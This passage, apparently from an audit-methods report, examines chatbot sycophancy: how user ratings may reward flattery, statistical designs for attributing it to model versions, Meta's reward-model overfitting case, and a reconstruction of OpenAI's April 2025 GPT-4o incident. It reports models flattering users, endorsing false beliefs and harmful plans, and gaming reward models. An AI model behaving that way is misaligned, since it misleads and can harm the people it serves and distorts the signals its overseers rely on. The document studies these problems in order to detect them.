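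### How users rated the flagged conversations

To study approval, the researchers used 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

In conversations with signs that a distortion had happened, positivity stayed above the baseline for beliefs but was well below it for value judgements and actions. One explanation is that people who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false, so they have no reason to be unhappy. The low ratings for actions are less surprising, because regret was one of the classifier's criteria. The result for value judgements has the weakest support, because the researchers never found a real example to test that classifier on.

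Potentially distorting conversations received higher ratings, which suggests that user feedback may be exploitable. This result is the most relevant to an audit, but several problems with the comparison could make those conversations look more popular than they are.

The classifier took the user's reaction into account. Its instructions for beliefs describe severe cases as ones where the user rarely or never pushes back, and generally treat a user who keeps objecting as less at risk. Users who object are probably also less likely to click thumbs-up. Suppose 30% of users object to a sycophantic answer and half of those approve of it anyway, while 90% of the rest approve. Overall approval is then 78%. If the classifier flags only the conversations without objections, approval in the flagged group will be 90%, and sycophantic answers will seem more popular than other answers even if those also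 get 78%. An auditor should have the classifier judge the chatbot's answer without seeing what the user wrote next.

The timing of the ratings may also have inflated the result. Positivity rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and potentially distorting conversations became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when users rated everything more favourably. Average positivity was 77.8% before June 2025 and 82.9% from June onwards. If potentially distorting conversations had been three times as common in the later period, and users had rated them the same as other conversations at the time, their overall positivity would still have been 81.2%, 1.4 points above the baseline. Comparing conversations from the same month would avoid this problem. The researchers found the same pattern within topics, so a different mix of topics probably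 doesn't explain the result.

It is also unclear what users were rating. Claude shows a thumbs button for each answer, but the classifier judged the whole conversation up to that point, which could include more than a hundred exchanges. A user may have liked the last answer and forgotten a bad one near the start. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers didn't hold answer quality fixed, so the difference in positivity is not an approval premium.

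The researchers also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers favoured the same kind of answers that the ratings seemed to. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of these, and the researchers picked the answers that the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the share of answers that supported a distortion, so the reward model had not learned a strong preference for such answers, but it didn't discourage them either.

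The label in that test covered some advice that most people would consider harmless. In one example, a tired user who hadn't eaten by the afternoon asked the chatbot to decide what they should do next. Two answers recommended eating and then doing more work on a report. The grader labeled the answer that gave direct orders as supporting disempowerment, but not the one that left the choice to the user. The reward model scored the direct answer higher, at 0.838 against −0.139. An audit that used this label would count some direct advice that users welcome as a problem.

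### Why the rise in 2025 has no clear cause

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the period, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs reached about 1% in August before partly declining. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the timing alone does not show that those models caused it.

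The rise took several months, which doesn't fit a single cause very well. A change in the model alone would probably have had an effect soon after release. The new models could still be responsible, since some users may have switched late or gradually come to trust them with more personal questions. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across its model generations, which would make the new models a less likely cause, but its summary of the study gives no figures for that claim.

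The users may have changed instead. Topics such as mental health and relationships made up a growing share of the rated conversations. This shift can't explain the whole rise, because potential for distortion also increased within those topics. Signs of vulnerability increased too, and by November 2025 about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability. The researchers couldn't tell whether more vulnerable people had started giving feedback or whether users had become more willing to talk about their problems.

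A change in what people rate could produce a rise even if the chatbot and its users stayed the same. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, including 500 with potential for distortion and 3,000 in which Claude's code failed. If Claude then gets better at coding and complaints about code fall to 1,000, the 500 conversations will make up 6.25% of the ratings instead of 5%. Software development's share of the ratings did fall. The sample can't show whether the number of ratings changed, because the researchers drew about 42,857 conversations from every full month.

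The paper's appendix also reports that in months when mental health was a more popular topic, a larger share of mental health conversations had potential for distortion, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from only 14 months, and any two things that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated. Comparing month-to-month changes would be a better test.

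A company that quickly deletes unrated conversations could still run the same classifier every week on a random sample of all conversations and keep only the totals. The totals would show whether the behaviour was increasing outside the rated sample, but the company would have to compare versions to attribute an increase to a particular model.

### Sycophancy rates in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy more directly. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. In 37,657 of these, people sought guidance about their own lives. A classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Willison (2026) quotes the study as finding sycophancy in 9% of the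 guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

Nine percent of the guidance conversations is about 3,400, or 0.5% of the 639,000. Either percentage could be reported, so an auditor should always say which conversations a rate covers. Restricting the count to guidance also reduces the effect of false flags. A false positive rate of 3% would make it impossible to count a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of conversations. Among the guidance conversations, with the same false positive rate and a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate would be about 7% instead of 9%. The results aren't comparable with those of *Who's in Charge?*, which used different definitions and counted all conversations.

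Anthropic used the findings to train Claude Opus 4.7, which it says was half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6. That result comes from a stress test in which the models continued real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, so it doesn't measure sycophancy in live traffic.

Kerns reports in *Selling Sycophancy* that Anthropic found users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with a baseline of 15%, and that pushback tended to increase sycophancy. But more frequent pushback can explain only a small part of the difference between topics. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations and users pushed back in 15%, so even if every sycophantic conversation involved pushback, Claude would have been sycophantic in 60% of the conversations with pushback. At the same 60%, the rate for relationships would be 12.6%, about half of the 25% that Anthropic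 measured. Another cause Kerns mentions is that Claude hears only the user's side of the story.

Pushback may also raise the measured rate of sycophancy without changing Claude's tendency to give in. The classifier checked whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that check if a user challenges it. A chatbot that gives in to every challenge will therefore look less sycophantic with users who never argue.

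### When a chatbot backs down

When a user tells a chatbot that it is wrong, the chatbot may back down. That is the correct response if the user is right, but if the user is wrong, it replaces a good answer with a bad one. An auditor therefore has to establish who was right before counting the change as sycophancy.

| | Conversations with pushback | Chatbot retreated | Retreat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
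| User was right | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| User was wrong | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Auditor couldn't tell | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **740** | **74%** |

The 74% total is almost useless on its own. Suppose a new version makes fewer mistakes, so that users are right in 200 of the conversations and wrong in 400, and the chatbot retreats at the same rate as before for each kind of pushback. The overall retreat rate falls to 66%, which makes the new version look firmer. But the number of wrongful retreats in the sample doubles from 100 to 200, because more of the pushback is mistaken.

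The important figure is the 50% for users who were wrong, but pushback may not have caused all of those retreats. Chatbots sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again, which the auditor can measure by repeating the questions without any objection. If the chatbot abandons 10% of its correct answers anyway, pushback accounts for about 40 of the 50 percentage points. The auditor should also judge the answer separately from its tone, since a chatbot may apologise at length and then repeat its correct answer.

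The auditor needs a way to decide whether the user or the chatbot was right without relying on a similar model, which may be swayed by the same bad arguments as the chatbot. Arithmetic, code with tests and questions with published answers are the safest places to start, but they may not be typical of the conversations where the chatbot gives in most.

Many disputes about personal matters can't be settled from the logs. A chatbot might say that a user's partner sounds controlling, then withdraw this when the user objects. The auditor doesn't know the partner, so they can't say which answer was better, but they can check what the user added. The chatbot had much more reason to reconsider if the user explained that the partner had asked about their plans only because of a medical appointment than if the user just repeated that the chatbot was wrong.

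In the invented sample, the user might give new facts in 200 of the 400 uncheckable conversations and none in the other 200. The chatbot might retreat in 170 (85%) of the first group and 110 (55%) of the second. A complete reversal without new facts suggests that either the first answer was too confident or the second was too compliant. The auditor can't tell which from the reversal alone, and so should report these cases separately and leave them out of the sycophancy rate.

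To find out whether users reward the chatbot for abandoning correct answers, the auditor can compare approval when it abandoned one with approval when it kept one. This takes a very large sample because users rarely leave ratings. If users rate 1% of conversations, the 200 in which the user was wrong would yield about two ratings, and getting 200 ratings would take about 20,000 such conversations. The user's next message provides more data, but users may thank the chatbot when it gives in and leave without replying when it doesn't. The auditor should therefore count users who stopped replying as a separate group.

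## Comparing model versions and reading production A/B tests

Weekly totals from the logs can show that sycophancy is rising, but not that a new model is responsible. An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version, is the most reliable way to find out.

### What random assignment can show

Two large random groups contain about the same share of beginners, programmers and lonely people, and they live through the same news and school holidays. If their behaviour then differs by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference. The estimate is

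effect = average outcome in the test group − average outcome in the control group.

This works only for outcomes that the company records, which in most A/B tests are user reactions rather than answer quality. Positive user responses in such a test were part of the reason OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

The company should count people in the group it assigned them to, even if they switch versions. If 10% of the test group dislike the new version and go back to the old one, leaving them out would make the new version look more popular than it is.

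Random assignment also makes the users in each group comparable, but it doesn't make the users who leave ratings comparable. If the new version's apologies lead fewer dissatisfied users to click thumbs-down, its positivity rate will rise even though no more users are satisfied. Asking a random sample of users from each group whether they were satisfied would avoid most of this problem.

### Releases without a control group

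Companies often release a version to everyone at once, and an auditor has to work with whatever the logs contain. The simplest approach is to compare the weeks before the release with the weeks after it, but an existing trend can then look like an effect of the release. Suppose the share of sycophantic answers has been rising by 0.1 percentage points a week and keeps rising at that rate. The average for the ten weeks after the release will be one percentage point higher than for the ten weeks before, even if the release changed nothing.

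An interrupted time series takes the earlier trend into account. The auditor fits

Yₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − T)·Dₜ,

where Yₜ is the share of sycophantic answers in week t, T is the week of the release, and Dₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The old trend is a + b·t. The jump at the release is c, and d is the change in slope afterwards. In the example, c and d would both be zero.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, which is hard to defend with only a few weeks of earlier data. It also works best for sudden changes, because a gradual rise, like the one in Claude conversations during 2025, leaves no clear jump to attribute to a release. If the company later withdraws the version, the auditor gets a second test, because few other causes would appear at the release and disappear at the withdrawal.

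Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group that didn't get the new version at the same time:

effect = (new-version group after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

In an invented example, a company releases a new model version to paying users at the start of May and to free users a month later.

| Share of answers graded sycophantic | April | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users (new version in May) | 6% | 9% | +3 points |
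| Free users (old version in both months) | 5% | 7% | +2 points |

The new version's estimated effect is 1 point, whereas a before-and-after comparison of paying users alone would have given 3. The estimate is right only if both groups' rates would have changed by the same number of points without the new version. If they would have changed by the same proportion, the paying users' rate would have risen by 40%, to 8.4%, without the new version, and the effect is only 0.6 points. The auditor can check which assumption fits earlier months better, and should report both estimates if the data don't make this clear.

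The comparison also has only two groups, so a new feature for paying users in May could produce the whole difference, even if the table covers many millions of answers. A release staggered across 20 countries would be much more informative, as long as the auditor calculates the margin of error from differences between countries.

### What else changed at the release

Many things can change together when a new model launches, as they did with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users were distressed to lose GPT-4o without warning. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back, raise usage limits and show users which model was answering.

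An auditor who compared July's ratings with August's would pick up anger about GPT-4o's removal as well as reactions to GPT-5's answers. Ratings of GPT-5 might then improve after GPT-4o's return because the unhappiest users had gone back to the older model. To avoid this, the auditor can group people by the model they used before the launch and follow everyone in each group, including those who switch models.

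The name "GPT-5" in a log can also cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, software that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals that include users switching models, their preferences between answers, and measured correctness, so approval can influence what users see through the router too. People who reach their usage limit get a smaller model. The mix of models behind the name can therefore change without an announced release, and the auditor needs to know which model wrote each answer.

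Soon after the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes the company as promising touches such as "Good question" and saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That result could depend on how the tests defined sycophancy. A classifier that counts compliments would probably detect a rise, while one that counts agreement with false claims might not.

Auditors can keep changes in users from affecting a comparison by giving every model version the same prompts. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with models released at different times and found no substantial trend towards more agreement or flattery. But test prompts may not reproduce what people experience in the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave matched prompts to four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through both their chat apps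 and the programming interface that developers use. As the title indicates, the results differed, so an outsider who tests only through the programming interface may not be measuring how the app behaves.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Dubois and colleagues in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user's input was phrased as a question instead of an assertion. A fixed set of prompts should therefore contain roughly the mix of questions and assertions that real users send.

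### Meta's seven-day tests

Nie and colleagues used A/B tests to judge each new version of Meta's AI characters. They typically gave the new version to 10% of traffic and compared it over seven days with another 10% that kept the current one. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch had positive results.

The two reported measures are engagement breadth, the average share of days on which an assigned user engaged with the characters, and engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. The largest gains for any version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

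Depth can mislead because the version affects which users are included in the average. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 users in the control group engage and send an average of 10 messages each, or 5,000 in total. A new version drives away 100 light users who would have sent two messages each, and everyone else behaves the same. The remaining 400 now average 12 messages, so depth rises by 20% while total use falls by 4%. Breadth would fall too, which is a good reason to read the two together. Version 11 gained 4.5% in breadth as well as 18.2% in depth, so a loss of light users probably doesn't explain its result.

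Some versions also changed more than the language model. Version 9 let users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. In version 10, the characters began to offer images unprompted, and breadth rose by another 2.1%, but Meta had made other improvements too. An auditor can't tell from that test how much the characters' conversation contributed.

Other tests at Meta each isolated a single change. In one, the researchers trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from older versions. Training on the newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

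### Version 12

Before a release, Meta calculates the new version's win rate, which is how often its reward models score the new version's answer higher than the old version's answer to the same prompt. At 50%, the two versions are tied. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65% on user traffic.

| Version 12 compared with the previous version | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward-model win rate, user traffic | 70.7% |
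| Reward-model win rate, internal traffic | 43.7% |
| Engagement breadth | +0.05% |
| Engagement depth | −2.9% |

If version 12 had really been much better, it should have won on both kinds of traffic. Its high score on one and low score on the other suggest it had learned to please one scorer, which is called reward-model overfitting and is an example of Goodhart's law.

The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because users and staff have different conversations and a version could suit one group and not the other. But in that case real users should have liked version 12, and they used it slightly less. The report describes the two rates in one place as results on different traffic and in another as results from reward models trained on different traffic, so it's unclear what they compare, though a large gap would be a warning either way.

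Meta now treats a large gap as a warning and tries to keep win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement recovered. The rule seems sensible, but the exact limit is based on one failure among eight releases.

More importantly, the rule protects Meta against a model that exploits the reward model without pleasing users, but a model that exploited the users themselves would pass. Suppose people come back more often to a character that always takes their side in arguments. A reward model that accurately predicts their reactions would score that character highly on both kinds of traffic, and the A/B test would show higher engagement. Version 12 was caught because users didn't respond as the reward model predicted. To catch a version that users like for the wrong reasons, the test needs a measure that doesn't depend on their reactions.

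### Sycophancy in live ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published one such measure. The company graded a random sample of answers for sycophancy in early A/B tests of gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with the most recent GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they could provoke a bad answer, the average sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052.

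This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the test was randomised and used real traffic. But OpenAI calls the result preliminary and gives only relative changes. A 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

The grading is a more serious concern because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If a similar grader also judged the live answers, part of the measured improvement could come from the model learning to be sycophantic in ways the grader misses. To check this, people could label a sample of answers from each group without knowing which model wrote them.

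Accuracy appears to have improved too. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 11.6% of gpt-5-main's answers and 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The newer model also made fewer correct claims per answer (5.9 versus 6.8), so it may have made fewer errors partly because it said less. These figures make it unlikely that the new model became less sycophantic by becoming less accurate, but they don't measure user approval.

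OpenAI says that after an update on 3 October 2025, 65–80% fewer responses to people in distress fell short of its standards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares that update with the 15 August model, but it uses deliberately difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

### Harm that builds up slowly

A week may be too short for users to discover that an answer was wrong or to change their habits. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Some of them said that when a social network changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along a simple exponential curve, a seven-day test would capture only about 15% of the final effect.

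The experts mostly agreed that effects rarely change direction, and thought published reversals get too much attention because they are interesting. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

However, they named changes to content quality as an exception. Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead ranked "trashy" videos lower, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Flattery may be closer to clickbait than to most of what Netflix tests, though nobody at the workshop is reported to have tested that.

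Bad answers can even increase user activity. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that people search more when a search engine gives worse results, before they give up on it. Similarly, a chatbot that gives vague answers could get more follow-up messages.

Google developed a way to separate what users have learned from the immediate effect of a change. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, tested whether showing more adverts teaches people to ignore them. They showed one group of browsers more adverts than another for about three months, then showed both groups the same adverts, so any remaining difference in clicks came from what people had learned.

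This method requires waiting until the end. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers also showed the extra adverts to a fresh random group of browsers each day, for that day only. Both groups saw the extra adverts on any given day, but only the long-term group had been seeing them for weeks.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) reports that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen or clicked before. Google cut the number of adverts in its mobile search results by about half, though short tests might have favoured showing more.

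A chatbot company could copy the design. Suppose that after three months, users of a new version accept 60% of its wrong answers, and the control group accepts 50% of equally wrong answers. The company then gives everyone the old version. If the first group still accepts 56% and the control group still accepts 50%, about six of the ten points come from a habit of checking less, which users carried over to the old version. The company should also try to survey people who left during the test, since those who stayed may be more trusting.

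### Predicting long-term results from early ones

Companies rarely want to wait three months. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several early outcomes into a prediction of the later one. From past data, the analyst estimates

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average long-term outcome Y for people with early outcomes s and background x. The analyst then calculates h for everyone in a new experiment and compares the two groups' averages.

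The key assumption is that, once you know a person's early outcomes and background, knowing which group they were in doesn't help you predict their long-term outcome. The early outcomes must therefore capture all of the change's long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further assumptions: assignment in the experiment is as good as random, and early and long-term outcomes are linked in the same way in the past data and the experiment.

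The method can work well. In a California job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues show that employment in the first six quarters could have replaced nine years of data and given standard errors 35% smaller. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

A change in sycophancy could easily break the key assumption that first-week returns predict long-term use equally well for the old and new versions. Suppose that, in past data, 60% of people who return to a chatbot in their first week still use it six months later, compared with 20% of the rest. A new version raises first-week returns from 50% to 55%. The index, which here is predicted six-month use, rises from 40% to 42%, so the company expects to gain users. But if the extra visits come from flattery that people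 tire of, perhaps only 50% of those who return in the first week will stay. Six-month use would then fall from 40% to 36.5%.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same kind of reversal, in which early engagement rises while long-term retention falls. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and trying to raise the early measure makes it more likely. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that sees that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Visits on day 7 go up, but they no longer predict much about activity on day 60.

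The choice of long-term outcome, Y, matters as much as the prediction. Six-month use and subscription renewals are mostly further signs of approval, so an audit should instead use an outcome such as later exam marks or bugs found in accepted code. The company would need past data that include those outcomes, and at least a few long experiments to check the predictions.

### A test that could detect approval-seeking

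A company that wants to know whether training on user feedback has made its model seek approval can build the following into an A/B test:

- Change one thing. The two versions should differ only in how much weight training gave to user feedback, with the same features, instructions and rating buttons.
- Decide in advance what would stop the launch, such as a one-point fall in accuracy, however much approval rises.
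- Measure quality and sycophancy beside approval. Graders should check random answers from both groups without seeing the version or the user's reaction.
- Ask a random sample of each group for ratings, and count everyone in the group they started in.
- Keep the test running for months if possible, then give both groups the same version and look for habits that remain.
- Keep a small holdout group on an older version through several releases.

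Grading enough answers takes the most work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 5% to 6%, the company would need to grade about 8,200 answers per group, each given to a different user. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2% with the same probability would take about 600 per group.

Even a large sample can miss harm to a small group of users. In the simulated therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to give bad advice to only 2% of users. If the rate of harmful answers to a group that size rose from 5% to 25%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. The company should therefore take extra samples from users who might be vulnerable, and identify them with information from before the test so that the new version can't affect who is included.

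A holdout group measures the combined effect of many product changes over a long period, rather than the effect of a single change. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes one that Facebook has kept for this purpose. Several chatbot releases could each add too little sycophancy to detect, but the total could be obvious in a comparison with users who had received none of them. The holdout can't show which release was responsible, and the people in it also miss real improvements. The company should still give them urgent safety fixes and record the dates, since each fix changes what is being compared.

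## Reconstructing the April 2025 GPT-4o incident

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made ChatGPT's default model flatter people and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. This is the best-documented case of a company linking user feedback to sycophancy in a live product. An auditor checks such an explanation by splitting it into steps and looking for evidence of each.

### The sequence of events

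The auditor first lists every change to the product by date. The dates below come from OpenAI's explanations and its release notes.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March | OpenAI releases the previous GPT-4o update |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI rolls out the new update in ChatGPT |
| Late on 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation |
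| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer one |

The exact times matter because users had different combinations of model and prompt within a few days. A screenshot from 28 April could show either the new model with the corrected prompt or the restored model. An auditor who collects examples from social media should therefore record when each conversation took place and leave out any that could have come from either model.

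### What OpenAI said had gone wrong

According to OpenAI's longer explanation, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

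OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts had generally looked good, and so had the A/B test. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

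Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that before the launch, engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it.

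Three employees also said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The discussion may never have reached the formal test reports, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The dated messages from the channel would show which explanation is correct.

### Checking the explanation link by link

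User approval could have made the released model more sycophantic through training, through the choice of HH over other candidates, or both. The table lists the evidence for each step.

| Link | Public evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | OpenAI's admission and many users' examples, but no measured rate | Documented, size unknown |
| Training included an additional reward from thumbs ratings | OpenAI's statement | Documented by the company only |
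| These ratings favoured sycophantic answers | OpenAI's remark that feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers | Inferred |
| The combined changes weakened the primary reward signal | OpenAI's stated belief, without weights or scores | Inferred |
| The thumbs reward made the model more sycophantic | No published comparison with a model trained without it | Missing |
| Good A/B results led OpenAI to launch | OpenAI's statement and employees' accounts | Documented |
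| Users in the test preferred HH because it was sycophantic | No published analysis | Missing |

It isn't clear how new the thumbs reward was. OpenAI's 29 April explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as something the company already used to teach its models, but three days later OpenAI called the signal "additional". Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected thumbs data for years, seemed not to have used it this way before. The company may have used the ratings less directly before April, for instance to choose training examples. If the March version had the same reward at the same weight, that reward alone would not explain why the April version was worse.

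Other kinds of user feedback had also shaped GPT-4o. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, people involved in the training describe showing users millions of pairs of slightly different answers. Researchers then used the users' preferences to train updates to the model. An audit of the thumbs reward alone would miss any effect of these comparisons.

OpenAI's public release notes for 25 April would not have helped an auditor find the new reward, because they didn't mention user feedback. They listed better timing for saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a more proactive way of guiding conversations.

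OpenAI could check whether thumbs ratings favoured sycophancy by estimating the approval premium in its own logs. It is plausible that they did, because raters in some public datasets preferred agreement, although those raters were comparing two answers instead of rating one.

The evidence that user feedback influenced the launch is much stronger than the evidence that it changed the model in training. Suppose five candidates are equally accurate but give sycophantic answers to 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 8% of prompts, and users prefer the more sycophantic ones. Picking the users' favourite produces a rate of 8%, 2 points above the average candidate's, even if OpenAI trained none of them on thumbs data. To find out whether selection had a similar effect with HH, an auditor would have to grade the rejected candidates for sycophancy, because users may have preferred HH for its better answers to science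 questions.

### How several harmless-looking changes can add up

OpenAI's claim that the changes did harm only in combination is at least coherent. In an invented example, the primary reward signal scores agreement with a false belief 0.4 points lower than correction. A thumbs signal scores agreement 0.3 points higher, and a second new signal scores it 0.2 points higher. Training adds the scores. The results below use the formula from Shapira and colleagues, with a β of 0.5 and a model that starts out agreeing with 20% of false beliefs.

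| Signals used in training | Combined score for agreeing, relative to correcting | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | −0.4 | 16.8% |
| Primary and thumbs | −0.1 | 19.2% |
| Primary and second new signal | −0.2 | 18.4% |
| All three | +0.1 | 20.8% |

Adding either new signal alone lowers the model's sycophancy below its initial 20%, so a comparison with the live version would not reveal a problem. Adding both raises sycophancy above 20%.

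An ablation, which is a training run that leaves out one ingredient, would reveal the problem earlier. In the example, leaving out the thumbs signal lowers agreement by 2.4 points, whether or not the second signal is present. In real training, the effects of the changes may not add up, so the auditor would ideally have a model for every combination of changes. OpenAI listed three changes, which would require eight models, but the list ended with "among others", so the full set would require more. If that costs too much, the most useful single run is the full April recipe without the thumbs reward.

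OpenAI didn't include an ablation in either of its explanations. It also didn't explain how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal, which is less obvious than how a competing reward would do so.

### Rival explanations

Memory could have made the model more agreeable by giving it more information about each user. OpenAI said memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. An auditor could give the same prompts to the withdrawn model and the previous version, with memory on and off. If the increase in sycophancy between versions were just as large with memory off, memory could not be the main cause.

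The system prompt may also have contributed. Willison suspected that OpenAI had fixed part of the problem by removing an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", though the company had not confirmed this. OpenAI did say that its prompt change on 27 April reduced much of the harm.

Even so, changing the prompt can fix a fault that the prompt didn't cause. Suppose that, with the same prompt, the previous model gives sycophantic answers to 6% of test messages and the new model to 12%. A corrected prompt brings the new model down to 7%. The correction removes five of the six extra percentage points, although the new model caused all six. The auditor therefore needs to test both models with both prompts.

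According to its first explanation, OpenAI also meant the update to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Engineers might have produced the flattery by training on examples of warm, encouraging answers, without any reward from users. OpenAI has not described any such examples, so outsiders can't tell how likely this is.

The previous version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, and that Altman had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The Wall Street Journal reported that the restored model remained sycophantic. The April changes can explain only the difference between HH and GG, not the sycophancy GG already had.

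The rollback doesn't identify the cause either. If sycophancy fell after OpenAI restored the earlier version, GG, that would support blaming the April update as a whole. It wouldn't show which part of the update was responsible, because OpenAI removed every part at once. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt the night before, which could explain some of the drop.

### Evidence from outside the company

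Outsiders had little chance to run a controlled test. Neowin (2025) reported on release that the new version was available only in ChatGPT, not through the API. The March version was available through the API, so researchers could test it at scale, but they had only a few days to question the new version by hand.

Most of the public examples come from users who posted striking answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told it had potential. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations that celebrated hunger. These examples prove that the model could behave badly, but they can't show how common the problem was, because people rarely post ordinary answers and some users were trying to provoke ridiculous ones.

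After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether a reporter was a god, and ChatGPT replied that there is no evidence that any human is literally a deity. One sensible answer from the restored model is very weak evidence of how it differed from the withdrawn one.

The people who complained online were also a different group from the A/B testers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the testers had liked HH, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Both could be true if most people enjoyed the model and a minority found it unbearable. OpenAI monitored user feedback over the release weekend but did not say in its explanations whether thumbs-up ratings fell. Ratings that stayed high while staff judged the behaviour unacceptable would be useful evidence that the signal was exploitable.

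Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly than OpenAI does, writing that teams examined what went into HH and discovered that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This suggests that an internal investigation reached a conclusion, but the article doesn't attribute the finding to particular employees or describe a test, so it may only repeat the company's reasoning. If the teams did retrain the model with less weight on those conversations and measure the difference, their results would fill the most important gap in OpenAI's account.

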